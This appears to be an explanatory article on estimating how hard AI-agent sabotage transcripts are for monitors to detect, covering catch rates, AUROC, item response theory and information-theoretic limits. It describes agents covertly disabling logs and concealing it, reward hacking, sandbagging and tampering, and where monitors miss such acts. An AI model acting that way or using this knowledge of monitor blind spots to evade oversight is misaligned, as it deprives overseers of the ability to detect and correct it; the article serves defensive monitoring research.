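# Estimating how hard a sabotage transcript is to detect across many monitors

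## Why a monitor's catch rate does not show how hard the attacks were

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, such as reading files, running commands and writing code. AI companies use agents for a growing part of their own work, including safety research and training new models. An agent with that much access could do real damage if it pursued goals its developers never intended, so some companies use a second AI model, called a monitor, to review records of the agents' actions, called transcripts. If a transcript looks like sabotage, the monitor flags it for a person, who reads it and decides what to do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, covers offline monitoring, in which the review comes after the agent has acted.

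Today's models rarely sabotage anything on their own, so testers mostly have to make transcripts that contain sabotage and then count how many the monitor flags. The percentage flagged is the catch rate. It rises when the monitor gets better or when the attacks get easier to spot, and testers can't tell from the catch rate alone which happened.

### From a transcript to a flag

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in its billing software. The transcript might run like this:

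1. The agent opens the test and the function it checks.
2. It finds a date in the wrong format and corrects it.
3. It opens an unrelated settings file and switches off the log of administrator logins.
4. It runs the tests, which pass.
5. It tells the user that it fixed the date bug, and leaves out the settings file.

Most of this is ordinary work. The sabotage is the third step and the silence about it in the fifth. A monitor receives the whole record as text, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a short explanation and a number. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the monitors scored suspicion from 1 to 10. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. These monitors received the user's messages, the agent's commands and the results, but none of the agent's private reasoning.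 Other monitors also receive the reasoning, which can make the same act much easier to detect.

A monitor flags a transcript when its score reaches a set threshold. If it gives the billing transcript an 8, it flags the transcript at a threshold of 7 but not at 9. But the same score can mean different things from different monitors. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research compared 16 language models as monitors of coding agents, asking each to rate how severe a failure was (*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, 2026). In one transcript, an agent that had only been asked to fix a bug and write tests instead ran a full production pipeline and changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the violation but scored it 2, while GPT-5.5 scored it 7. At a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 catches this transcript and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses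 it, even though both noticed what the agent did.

### Catch rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

In this invented example, a monitor scores 15 transcripts. Five are attack samples, which the testers know contain sabotage or another hidden harmful act, and ten are benign. The last two columns of the table show the result of flagging every transcript with that row's score or higher.

| Score | Attack samples with this score | Benign transcripts with this score | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
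| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The catch rate is the share of attack samples that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign transcripts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging never lowers either rate. This monitor has a catch rate of 40%, 60% or 80% depending on the threshold, so a catch rate means very little without its false-positive rate.

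AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack sample scores higher than a random benign transcript, with ties counted as half. For example, five attack samples and ten benign transcripts make 50 pairs. If the attack sample scores higher in 40 pairs and ties in 4, the AUROC is 42/50, or 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5.

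A monitor needs a threshold, and developers have good reason to set it using benign transcripts, because nearly everything a deployed monitor reads is benign and reviewers have limited time. If a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day and one of them contains sabotage, a false-positive rate of 5% sends about 500 benign transcripts to the reviewers, and a rate of 0.3% sends about 30. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said its researchers review around 50 transcripts a week by hand, after further filtering of the monitors' flags. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. The tester therefore first decides how many false alarms reviewers can handle, sets the threshold at the score that produces that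 many on benign transcripts, and only then measures the catch rate.

This order also makes monitors easier to compare, because a monitor that scores everything high gets a higher threshold. Tuning the threshold on attack samples would be worse, because a threshold set to catch 90% of some set of attacks moves whenever the set gets easier or harder, and the false-positive rate changes with it.

The result still depends on how hard the attacks are to detect. Replacing the attack sample that scored 2 with a more blatant one that scores 9 raises the catch rate at a threshold of 7 from 60% to 80%, and the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.95, even though the monitor and the benign transcripts stay the same.

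### Two monitors and two sets of attacks

Suppose monitor A catches 80% of one set of attack samples and monitor B catches 60% of another, both at the same false-positive rate. Whether A is the better monitor also depends on A's catch rate on the second set and B's on the first, which nobody has measured. Each row below fits the two known results.

| A on set 1 (known) | B on set 1 | A on set 2 | B on set 2 (known) | What would follow |
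| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | A is better; the sets are equally hard |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | The monitors are equal; set 2 is harder |
| 80% | 90% | 40% | 60% | B is better; set 2 is much harder |
| 80% | 30% | 95% | 60% | A is much better; set 1 is harder |

More samples of the same kind would not help. A million transcripts in each set would make the two known percentages very precise, but all four rows would still fit them.

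Some overlap between the sets helps. Suppose each set has 100 samples, 40 of which appear in both, and A and B each catch 28 of those 40. The monitors then look about equally good, though 40 samples leave some room for chance. A catches 52 of the 60 samples that only it was run on, and B catches 32 of its 60. The gap between A's overall catch rate of 80% and B's 60% therefore comes from the samples, and set 2 is harder. Running a third monitor on both sets would also make them comparable. Item response theory, the statistics behind modern exams, makes this kind of comparison for many monitors and many samples at once.

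The inference assumes that roughly the same samples are hard for both monitors. If different samples are hard for A and B, the 40 shared ones might make either monitor look better than it is.

The choice of test transcripts can greatly change a monitor's catch rate. One monitor in Anthropic's report flagged 92% of a set of synthetic transcripts that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour, and 70% of 69 transcripts in which Claude Mythos Preview had completed a hidden harmful objective. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary internal traffic. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, kept the monitor and the tasks fixed and found that the monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of attacks, depending on how they had produced the attack transcripts.

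### Where labelled transcripts come from

To compute any of these figures, testers need transcripts whose contents they already know. They find misbehaviour that occurred naturally, instruct an agent to misbehave, or edit a failure into a real session.

METR's dataset MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) combines natural and prompted examples. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

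| Kind of transcript in MALT | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Natural, with a labelled behaviour | 171 |
| Prompted or edited to show a behaviour | 1,505 |
| Benign, confirmed by a human reviewer | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed by hand | 8,229 |

The natural examples are the most realistic, but there are very few. The largest group is 103 cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets around the rules of a task instead of solving it. METR found these through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then had people check each one. A case with no anomalous score or matching keyword was less likely to enter the dataset, so the natural examples probably over-represent cases that are easy to detect. METR also looked for natural sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no severe examples.

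Deciding what counts as each behaviour also takes work. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each behaviour, tried it on 100 random runs, and rewrote it after spot checks. A second model then sceptically checked the cases flagged as severe.

By prompting agents to misbehave, testers can produce as many examples as they can pay for. They usually give an agent an ordinary main task and a secret side task, then delete the secret instruction before the monitor sees the transcript. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses such hidden side tasks as a proxy for sabotage. The labels can be very reliable. Storf and colleagues ran code at the end of each session to check whether the agent had completed the side task, and dropped the roughly 49% of side-task transcripts in which it had not. However, this filtering removes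 all failed attempts, and a real saboteur would presumably fail some of the time.

An agent acting on instructions also tends to reveal them. For MALT's sandbagging examples, METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, and the model often mentioned this instruction in its reasoning. METR had another model edit out those mentions, but still judged that the prompted examples were often obvious and warned that agents might behave more subtly.

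For the third method, Apollo Research started from real coding sessions and had an AI editor insert failures such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. The rest of each session is real, and the testers know which failure they put in. But the mix of failures reflects the testers' choices, and the worst ones are hard to insert plausibly. Only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts had the top severity of 10. A chain of language models assigned the severity labels, helped by information about what the editor had inserted. A monitor therefore does well on this test by agreeing with other models, and Apollo Research calls this circularity its most important caveat.

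On the hand-reviewed part of MALT, METR's best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-positive rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Sandbagging may be harder to detect, but the reward hacking came from agents acting unprompted, the sandbagging came mostly from one model instructed to do it, and the monitors were given a different prompt for each. The nine-point gap in catch rates therefore combines any effect of the behaviour with any effects of the source and the monitor's prompt.

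A miss does not always mean that the sample was hard, either. In one MALT transcript that METR counted among the obvious cases, an agent tampered with the clock that timed its program. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

### Who needs a figure that does not depend on the monitor

Outsiders who want to compare companies face the same two-monitor problem. GovAI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to have published anything about their offline monitoring, and that both test it on synthetic attacks. In November 2026, Griffin and colleagues also listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose recent safety reports include such tests. Unless two companies run some of the same samples, outsiders can't tell whether a gap in catch rates, like the one between A's 80% and B's 60%,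 comes from the monitors or the attacks.

GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot assess how effective the monitoring is from what the companies publish. One reason is that the reported tests may be easy. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but that test was easy if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour. Another reason is that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but not how often the attack gets through the later filters to a human. (The April report does describe one small trial of a later filter, which passed on four attacks out of five.) GovAI recommends that companies report the share that reaches human review and the share that reviewers then escalate, and that they make their synthetic attacks resemble real ones. A measure of difficulty would not show whether the attacks are realistic, since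 a sample can be very hard to catch and still look nothing like what a misaligned agent would do.

*Introducing MonitoringBench* presents a set of 2,644 transcripts as "difficulty-graded". Those grades are useful to other developers only if they hold for monitors that the set's builders never tried, and there is some reason to doubt that they always will. Anthropic tested two versions of its monitor on 69 transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview and on a set called MonitorBench Hard. The earlier version caught 70% of the Mythos Preview transcripts and 90% of MonitorBench Hard. The later version, which reasons before it answers, caught 93% and 87%, so the set that was harder for the earlier version was slightly easier for the later one. This could easily be noise, because MonitorBench Hard has only 20 transcripts and Anthropic used a slightly different classifier on it. It is also less clear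 what a grade means when someone has selected or altered the samples to get past a particular monitor.

Developers also want to know whether their monitor has improved. The later Anthropic monitor caught 93% of those 69 transcripts, up from 70% for its predecessor. Because the transcripts were the same, easier attacks can't explain the rise. But the later monitor also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%, so some of the gain may come from flagging more transcripts of every kind. A developer can check this by adjusting the threshold until the false-positive rates match. There is no such simple correction when the attack samples change along with the monitor, as they will whenever a new agent model produces a new set of attacks.

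## What "hard to detect" can mean

To tell a better monitor from an easier set of attacks, a developer needs a number for how hard each attack sample is. At least five different numbers could serve:

1. the suspicion score that one monitor gives the sample
2. the share of a panel of monitors that misses it
3. a latent difficulty, which a statistical model estimates from the panel's catches and misses
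4. the difficulty for a class of observers with stated information and computing power
5. the limit for any observer at all, which depends on how closely attack transcripts resemble benign ones

For a blatant attack, all five will usually agree. For subtler ones they can disagree completely.

### One monitor, a panel and a latent scale

Raw scores are hard to compare across monitors, since one monitor's 2 can be another's 7. A better measure is the share of benign transcripts that the monitor scores at least as high as the attack sample. If a monitor gives the sample a 6, and 3% of benign transcripts get a 6 or more, then the monitor can catch the sample only at a false-positive rate of 3% or higher. This measure can be compared across monitors, but it still describes how hard the sample is for one monitor. o4-mini scored the clock-tampering transcript 0, which made it as hard as a sample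 can be for that monitor, though METR counted it among the obvious cases.

The panel's miss share is the percentage of monitors that miss the sample when all of them run at the same false-positive rate. One monitor's mistake matters much less than it would if that monitor were used alone. But a panel of weak monitors will miss nearly everything, and copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes.

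Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, as well as on how many fail. They therefore use item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together. On its scale, a monitor whose ability equals a sample's difficulty catches that sample half the time. Suppose ten weak monitors, all of ability −1, read one sample, ten strong monitors, all of ability +1, read another, and five in each group miss. The miss share is 50% for both samples, but the latent difficulties are about −1 and +1. Any given monitor's odds of catching the first sample would be about seven times its odds of catching the second.

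This correction matters most when different monitors read different samples. If every monitor reads every sample equally often, Sun and colleagues' simple model ranks the samples in the same order as the miss share does.

### Difficulty for a class of observers

A panel contains only the monitors that someone chose to run. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead consider everything that a given kind of observer could work out. They represent the observer as a set V of prediction rules, such as all the models a developer could get by fine-tuning one language model. V-information is how much better the best rule in V predicts a label with the text than without it. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, which assumes unlimited computing power and is the standard measure of how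 much information one variable gives about another.

Encryption shows how Shannon information and V-information differ. Encrypting a message with RSA, a common public-key scheme, leaves its Shannon information unchanged, because an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text. But its V-information for ordinary language-processing models falls to about zero. Decrypting the message restores the V-information, so computation can create usable information without new data.

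V-information is an average over many examples. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned it into a figure for one example, called pointwise V-information or PVI. For a transcript x with the true label y, it is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′[x](y) is the probability that the best model in V assigns to the true label given the transcript, and g[∅](y) is the probability that the best model assigns to it when the input is blank. To compute PVI, a tester fine-tunes one copy of a model on labelled transcripts and another on the same labels with blank inputs, then compares the two on new transcripts, where a higher PVI means an easier sample.

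Suppose half of the transcripts in a test are attacks, so the blank-input model gives "attack" a probability of 0.5. If reading an attack transcript raises this to 0.9, the PVI is 0.85 bits. If the probability stays at 0.5, the PVI is zero. If it falls to 0.1, the PVI is −2.32 bits, and the model would have done better without reading the transcript.

PVI can also vary between model families. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different models' PVI values had correlations above 0.80 on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on a set about grammar. They attribute the lower correlations to the grammar set containing less usable information.

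Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that V-information reflects a particular class of models rather than the intrinsic difficulty of the task. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that item response theory does not formally relate difficulty to the model being evaluated. Both objections hold, because pointwise V-information (PVI) depends on the model class V, and latent difficulty depends on the panel of monitors used to estimate it.

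The two figures can still differ for the same models, because V contains the best model that fine-tuning could produce, while a panel usually contains models that have only been prompted. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study this kind of shortfall in monitors that read an agent's reasoning. They split it into an information gap, where the monitor misjudges what the reasoning implies about the agent's output, and an elicitation error, where the monitor would judge the output wrongly even if it could see it. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models. If so, a whole panel may miss samples that the same models would catch with a better prompt or longer reasoning.

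### The limit for any observer

Unlimited computing power does not help when attack and benign transcripts look alike. Let P(x) be the chance that an attack transcript is exactly x, and Q(x) the same chance for a benign transcript. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

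At any threshold, a monitor flags some set A of all possible transcripts. Its catch rate is P(A) and its false-positive rate is Q(A), so the catch rate minus the false-positive rate is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over A. This sum is largest when A contains every transcript with P(x) > Q(x) and no others, because A then includes all the positive differences and none of the negative ones. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference. That half is TV(P, Q). Therefore

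catch rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV(P, Q)

If the total variation (TV) distance is 0.3 and the false-positive rate is 1%, no monitor can catch more than 31% of the attacks. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies this bound to detectors of AI-written text, but the proof holds for any two distributions. The paper also gives an upper bound on AUROC of ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is about 0.76 for a distance of 0.3.

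The best achievable catch rate can be far below the ceiling. In this invented example, a monitor's only information about a transcript is which of three kinds it is.

| Kind of transcript | Share of attacks (P) | Share of benign transcripts (Q) | P − Q | P ÷ Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs a bug | 40% | 70% | −0.30 | 0.57 |
| Repairs a bug and edits a settings file | 30% | 25% | +0.05 | 1.2 |
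| Repairs a bug and switches off a log | 30% | 5% | +0.25 | 6 |

The distance is again 0.3. The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a transcript is among attacks divided by how probable it is among benign transcripts. The best possible monitor flags the transcripts with the highest ratios first. At a 1% false-positive rate, it can flag only a fifth of the transcripts that switch off a log, so it catches 6% of the attacks rather than the ceiling of 31%. It reaches the ceiling at a 30% false-positive rate, where it flags the last two kinds of transcript and catches 60% of the attacks. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, note that a likelihood-ratio detector reaches the ceiling, but in general it does so only when it flags everything with a ratio above 1. Reviewers with limited time need a much lower false-positive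 rate than that threshold gives.

The distance describes two whole distributions, not the difficulty of a single sample. The corresponding measure for one sample is its likelihood ratio. An attack that switches off a log has a ratio of 6 and is fairly easy to detect. An attack that looks like a plain repair has a ratio of 0.57, so an ideal observer would become less suspicious after reading it.

Both figures change with the benign traffic. Suppose the company starts replacing its logging system, so 25% of benign transcripts now switch off a log and only 50% are plain repairs. The attacks are the same, but the distance falls to 0.1, the ceiling at a 1% false-positive rate falls to 11%, and the likelihood ratio for switching off a log falls from 6 to 1.2.

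The limit also holds only for a monitor that reads one transcript at a time. If a monitor reads two independent transcripts and knows that both come from attacks or both from benign runs, the distance in the original example rises from 0.3 to 0.44. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples grows. Reading transcripts together would help against an agent that sabotages many tasks, but not if it sabotages only one.

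Nobody knows the distance between the two distributions for real agent traffic, and estimating it from a finite sample of text is very difficult. Test results can give a minimum. METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking at a 5% false-positive rate, so the two distributions in that test were probably at least 0.82 apart. A low catch rate doesn't give a maximum, because a better monitor might exist.

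### Cases that separate the five

Watermarks, hidden signals that a developer puts into AI-written text using a secret key, show that an observer with limited computing power may be able to use far less information than an unlimited observer could extract. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), describes schemes whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from ordinary model output without the key. Detection can be easy with the key, and no scheme can hide its watermark from an observer with unlimited computing power, even one without the key.

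The table below compares the five measures in four cases. The class of observers here consists of all current language models and human specialists, with ordinary computing power and no secret keys.

| Case | One monitor | Panel's miss share | Latent difficulty | Class of observers | Any observer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor overlooks an obvious attack | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
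| Only weak monitors read a fairly easy sample | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| The panel lacks the specialist knowledge to understand the sample | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| RSA encryption hides the only evidence | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Easy |

For any two of the measures, at least one row has them disagreeing.

### Severity, rarity and ambiguity

Severity is how much harm an act does, which is different from how hard the act is to detect. An agent that openly deletes a production database does a lot of harm but is easy to catch, while one that nudges a few test results in its own favour may do little harm and be very hard to catch.

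Rarity is how seldom attacks occur. In the three-row example, flagging every transcript that switches off a log catches 30% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, however rare attacks are. Rarity changes the share of flags that are false alarms, but not the catch rate or the likelihood ratio.

PVI depends on the share of transcripts that are attacks. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of an attack from 50% to 90%, a PVI of 0.85 bits. If only 1% of transcripts are attacks, the same evidence raises the probability to about 8%, a PVI of 3.06 bits. PVI values from a test with equal numbers of attack and benign transcripts are therefore not comparable with values from a realistic mix.

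A label is ambiguous if people who know all the facts would still disagree about it. Ambiguous or mistaken labels can make a sample look hard to detect. Among the grammar examples with the lowest PVI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found several that they judged mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical. They also found that human annotators agreed less about examples with low PVI. Latent difficulty can have the same problem. If testers wrongly label a benign transcript as an attack, good monitors will "miss" it and it will look very hard. One check is to show several people everything the testers know, including any secret instruction to the agent. The label is ambiguous if they disagree, and the sample is hard if they agree but the monitors still miss it.

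### Three difficult cases

Suppose one agent deliberately fails a task, another honestly tries and fails, and their transcripts are identical. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proves that no checker can be right about both if it sees only what the two runs have in common. But a panel of monitors that flags runs readily might flag both. The attack would then have a miss share of zero and a low latent difficulty, even though no monitor could tell it from the honest run. Testers would notice this only if they also tested the panel on the honest run.

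Attacks and benign runs can produce the same transcript at different rates. If a transcript makes up 1% of attacks and 0.01% of benign runs, its likelihood ratio is 100. Flagging it could still be a good policy, even though Huang's result rules out a monitor that is always right.

Whether two runs look identical also depends on which record of them the monitor reads. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares monitors that read the transcript with monitors that read activations, the numbers inside a model as it runs. If a monitor does not know the model's weights, activations can provide information that the transcript lacks, such as a tendency the model acquired in fine-tuning. A limit on what any observer can detect therefore applies only to observers of the same record.

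In the second case, an agent writes a bug that makes an audit script skip the last entry, and nobody can tell from the transcript whether the bug was deliberate. A careful monitor may find the transcript easy to classify if the label is "contains a harmful bug", but it can be very hard if the label is "contains deliberate sabotage". If testers secretly told the agent to plant the bug, they know the sabotage label is correct, even though the transcript is hard to classify. If the bug arose naturally, even the testers may not know the right label.

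More context can help a little. In one customer-service run that Huang examined, an agent read twice that a customer had mobile data left, said so, and then sold the customer a top-up that only made sense if the data had run out. Checking the agent's stated reasons can reveal this contradiction, while checking its actions against a list of permitted ones may not. The contradiction does not establish intent, and Huang makes no claim about the model's internal beliefs. But a monitor can use the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often saboteurs produce this pattern than honest agents do.

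The third case is a transcript that only a specialist can understand, such as a change to an unusual hardware design. If no monitor on the panel understands it, the miss share is 100%, and no upper limit on the latent difficulty can be estimated from the data. The transcript may be easy for a class of observers that includes specialists, and a plain-language explanation of the design could make it easy for the original panel too. A generally weak monitor that happens to know the field may also catch the transcript while much stronger monitors miss it, which a single scale of ability can't represent well.

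### What "independent of any single monitor" can claim

Testers can check whether a difficulty estimate is independent of any single monitor. They estimate difficulty with one set of monitors, then see whether the estimate predicts which transcripts other monitors from the same stated population miss. Kordi and colleagues did something similar with ordinary test questions. They estimated difficulty on six datasets, using the answers of more than 4,000 language models for each, then tested Qwen3 models whose answers had not been used in the estimates. These models' accuracy fell consistently as estimated difficulty rose.

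The same estimates correlated poorly with human-based measures of difficulty. The highest correlation across all these measures and datasets was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems. In that same set, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. What is hard for language models in general may therefore not be hard for people, so whether human auditors struggle to detect the same sabotage as AI monitors should be tested separately.

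Any estimate of how hard a transcript is to detect depends on which monitors are considered. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians ran into a similar problem when they tried to define a random sequence as one that passes every possible test of randomness. No sequence qualifies, because for any sequence there is a test that rejects only that sequence. Likewise, for any attack transcript there is a possible monitor that flags only that transcript. This monitor catches the attack with no false positives, unless honest agents produce the same transcript.

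Mathematicians solved this by allowing only tests that an algorithm can carry out, and cryptographers later allowed only those that run efficiently. The equivalent for an attack sample is to specify which monitors it is hard for, what prompts and records they receive, their false-positive rate, and the benign traffic used to measure that rate.

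## Modelling monitors as test-takers and transcripts as exam questions

Once a developer has chosen the monitors, their prompts and their false-positive rate, the test results fit in a table. Each row is a monitor, each column is an attack sample, and each cell contains a 1 for a catch or a 0 for a miss. An exam produces the same kind of table, with students in the rows and questions in the columns. Item response theory (IRT) can therefore treat the monitor as a test-taker, the attack sample as a question (or "item"), and a catch as a correct answer.

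Researchers have already used IRT on similar tables. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) treated 192 language models as test-takers and the prompts in eight safety benchmarks as items, and counted safe responses as correct. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) applies related models to people who decide whether two pieces of evidence match. These examiners are more like monitors than the language models are, because they judge evidence whose true status the testers already know.

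### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model comes from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who faced a problem much like that of the two monitors and two sets of attacks. In 1951, Denmark's Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties. As Rasch recalled in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977), these pupils had usually read harder texts as they improved, so a pupil could make the same number of errors every year and still be getting much better.

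Rasch's solution was to give each person and each text a number of its own. For questions with right and wrong answers, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, multiplied a person's ability by a question's easiness to get the odds of a correct answer. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction, which gives the usual modern form:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

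Here θ is the monitor's ability, b is the sample's difficulty, and θ − b is the log-odds that the monitor catches the sample, in logits. A monitor catches a sample 50% of the time when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one logit higher, and 88% when it is two logits higher.

For a sample with a difficulty of 0.5, the model gives these chances:

| Monitor's ability θ | θ − b | Chance of a catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
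| −2 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

A panel with abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 catches this sample 50% of the time on average. A weaker panel, with abilities of −2, −1, 0 and 1, catches it 31% of the time. The miss rate rises from 50% to 69%, but the sample's difficulty, b, is 0.5 in both cases.

The model also assumes that a monitor's verdicts are independent once its ability is known. Rasch pointed out that answers to different questions can still be strongly correlated, since able people tend to do well on all of them. But the assumption fails if, for example, ten attack samples use the same trick, because a monitor that can detect the trick will probably catch all ten.

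### Discrimination, guessing and slips

In the Rasch model, an extra logit of ability improves the odds of a catch by the same factor for every sample. The two-parameter model drops this restriction by giving each sample a discrimination, a:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a is high, a monitor's chance of catching the sabotage rises steeply as its ability passes b, but when a is low, strong monitors do only slightly better than weak ones. The two invented samples below show why this matters.

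| Monitor's ability θ | Sample X (a = 2, b = 0.5) | Sample Y (a = 0.5, b = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 5% | 38% |
| 0 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |

Sample X has a higher difficulty b than sample Y and is harder for weak monitors, but Y is harder for strong ones. Catching Y might require knowledge of an obscure software library, which strong monitors are only slightly more likely to have. When two samples differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the monitor.

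When a sample's discrimination, a, is near zero, its difficulty, b, is almost meaningless. Software typically calculates b by dividing by an estimate proportional to a, so a tiny a can make b enormous and unstable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted two-parameter models to results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. Testers should therefore check a sample's discrimination before trusting its difficulty.

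Two further parameters allow for guesses and slips. With a guessing rate g and a slip rate s, the model becomes

P(catch) = g + (1 − g − s) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The weakest monitor now catches the sample with probability g, and the strongest misses it with probability s. The value of g should be near the false-positive rate, because a monitor whose scores contain no information about sabotage still catches about 5% of attacks if its false-positive rate is 5%. With g and s included, the chance of a catch at θ = b is slightly different from one half.

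Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the two-parameter model was usually the best choice for their safety benchmarks. They rejected equal discriminations on all eight, and within each benchmark the discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit enough to justify it on only one benchmark, and adding a slip parameter as well was not justified on any. Guessing may matter more for monitors, because a monitor that produces false positives will also flag some sabotage by luck. Testers can probably ignore guessing at a false-positive rate of 1%, but not at 20%.

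### Choosing a zero point

In the Rasch model, the chance of a catch depends only on the difference between θ and b. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so testers have to choose where to put zero because it can't be estimated from the data. In the two-parameter model, testers also have to choose the unit, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged.

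Rasch suggested setting the difficulty of one reference item to zero. Another common choice is to set the panel's average ability to zero, but this is risky when panels change. In the earlier example, the stronger panel has an average ability of 0.5 and the weaker one −0.5. If testers centre the scale on whichever panel they use, the same sample has a difficulty of 0 with the stronger panel and 1 with the weaker one. Its difficulty stays the same only if both panels use the same zero, which requires some samples or monitors in common.

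Units also vary between papers. Takayama and Shimizu multiply a(θ − b) by 1.702, a traditional constant that makes the logistic curve nearly match the normal curve. A discrimination of 1 in their paper therefore equals 1.702 in the formula above.

### Estimating difficulty from verdicts

Testers see only the catches and misses, and must estimate both the monitors' abilities and the transcripts' difficulties from them. The usual method is marginal maximum likelihood, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used. The example in these steps allows only two abilities, −1 and +1, and treats them as equally likely. Real software uses many ability values along a bell curve.

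1. Choose a distribution for the monitors' abilities. The standard choice is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which also settles the zero point and the unit.
2. Guess a starting difficulty for each sample from the share of monitors that missed it. Suppose three samples start at −1, 0 and 1.
3. For each monitor, work out how probable its whole row of verdicts would be at each possible ability. Suppose a monitor catches the two easier samples and misses the hardest. At an ability of −1, the probability of this row is 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.88, or 0.12. At +1, it is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50, or 0.32.
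4. Divide each monitor between the possible abilities in proportion to these probabilities, weighted by the distribution from step 1. This monitor counts as 0.73 of a monitor at +1 and 0.27 of a monitor at −1.
5. Add up the fractions for the whole panel and adjust each difficulty until the model predicts the right number of catches. Suppose ten monitors come to 6 at +1 and 4 at −1, and three of the ten caught the hardest sample. Its starting difficulty of 1 predicts about 3.5 catches, which is too many. Raising it to 1.25 brings the prediction down to 3.
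6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the new difficulties until they stop changing.
7. Keep the difficulties fixed and find the most probable ability for each monitor.

The word "marginal" refers to averaging over the possible abilities. In the example, the monitor's row has an average probability of 0.22, halfway between 0.12 and 0.32. The method looks for the difficulties that maximize the product of these averages over all monitors. With the two-parameter model, step 5 also adjusts the discriminations.

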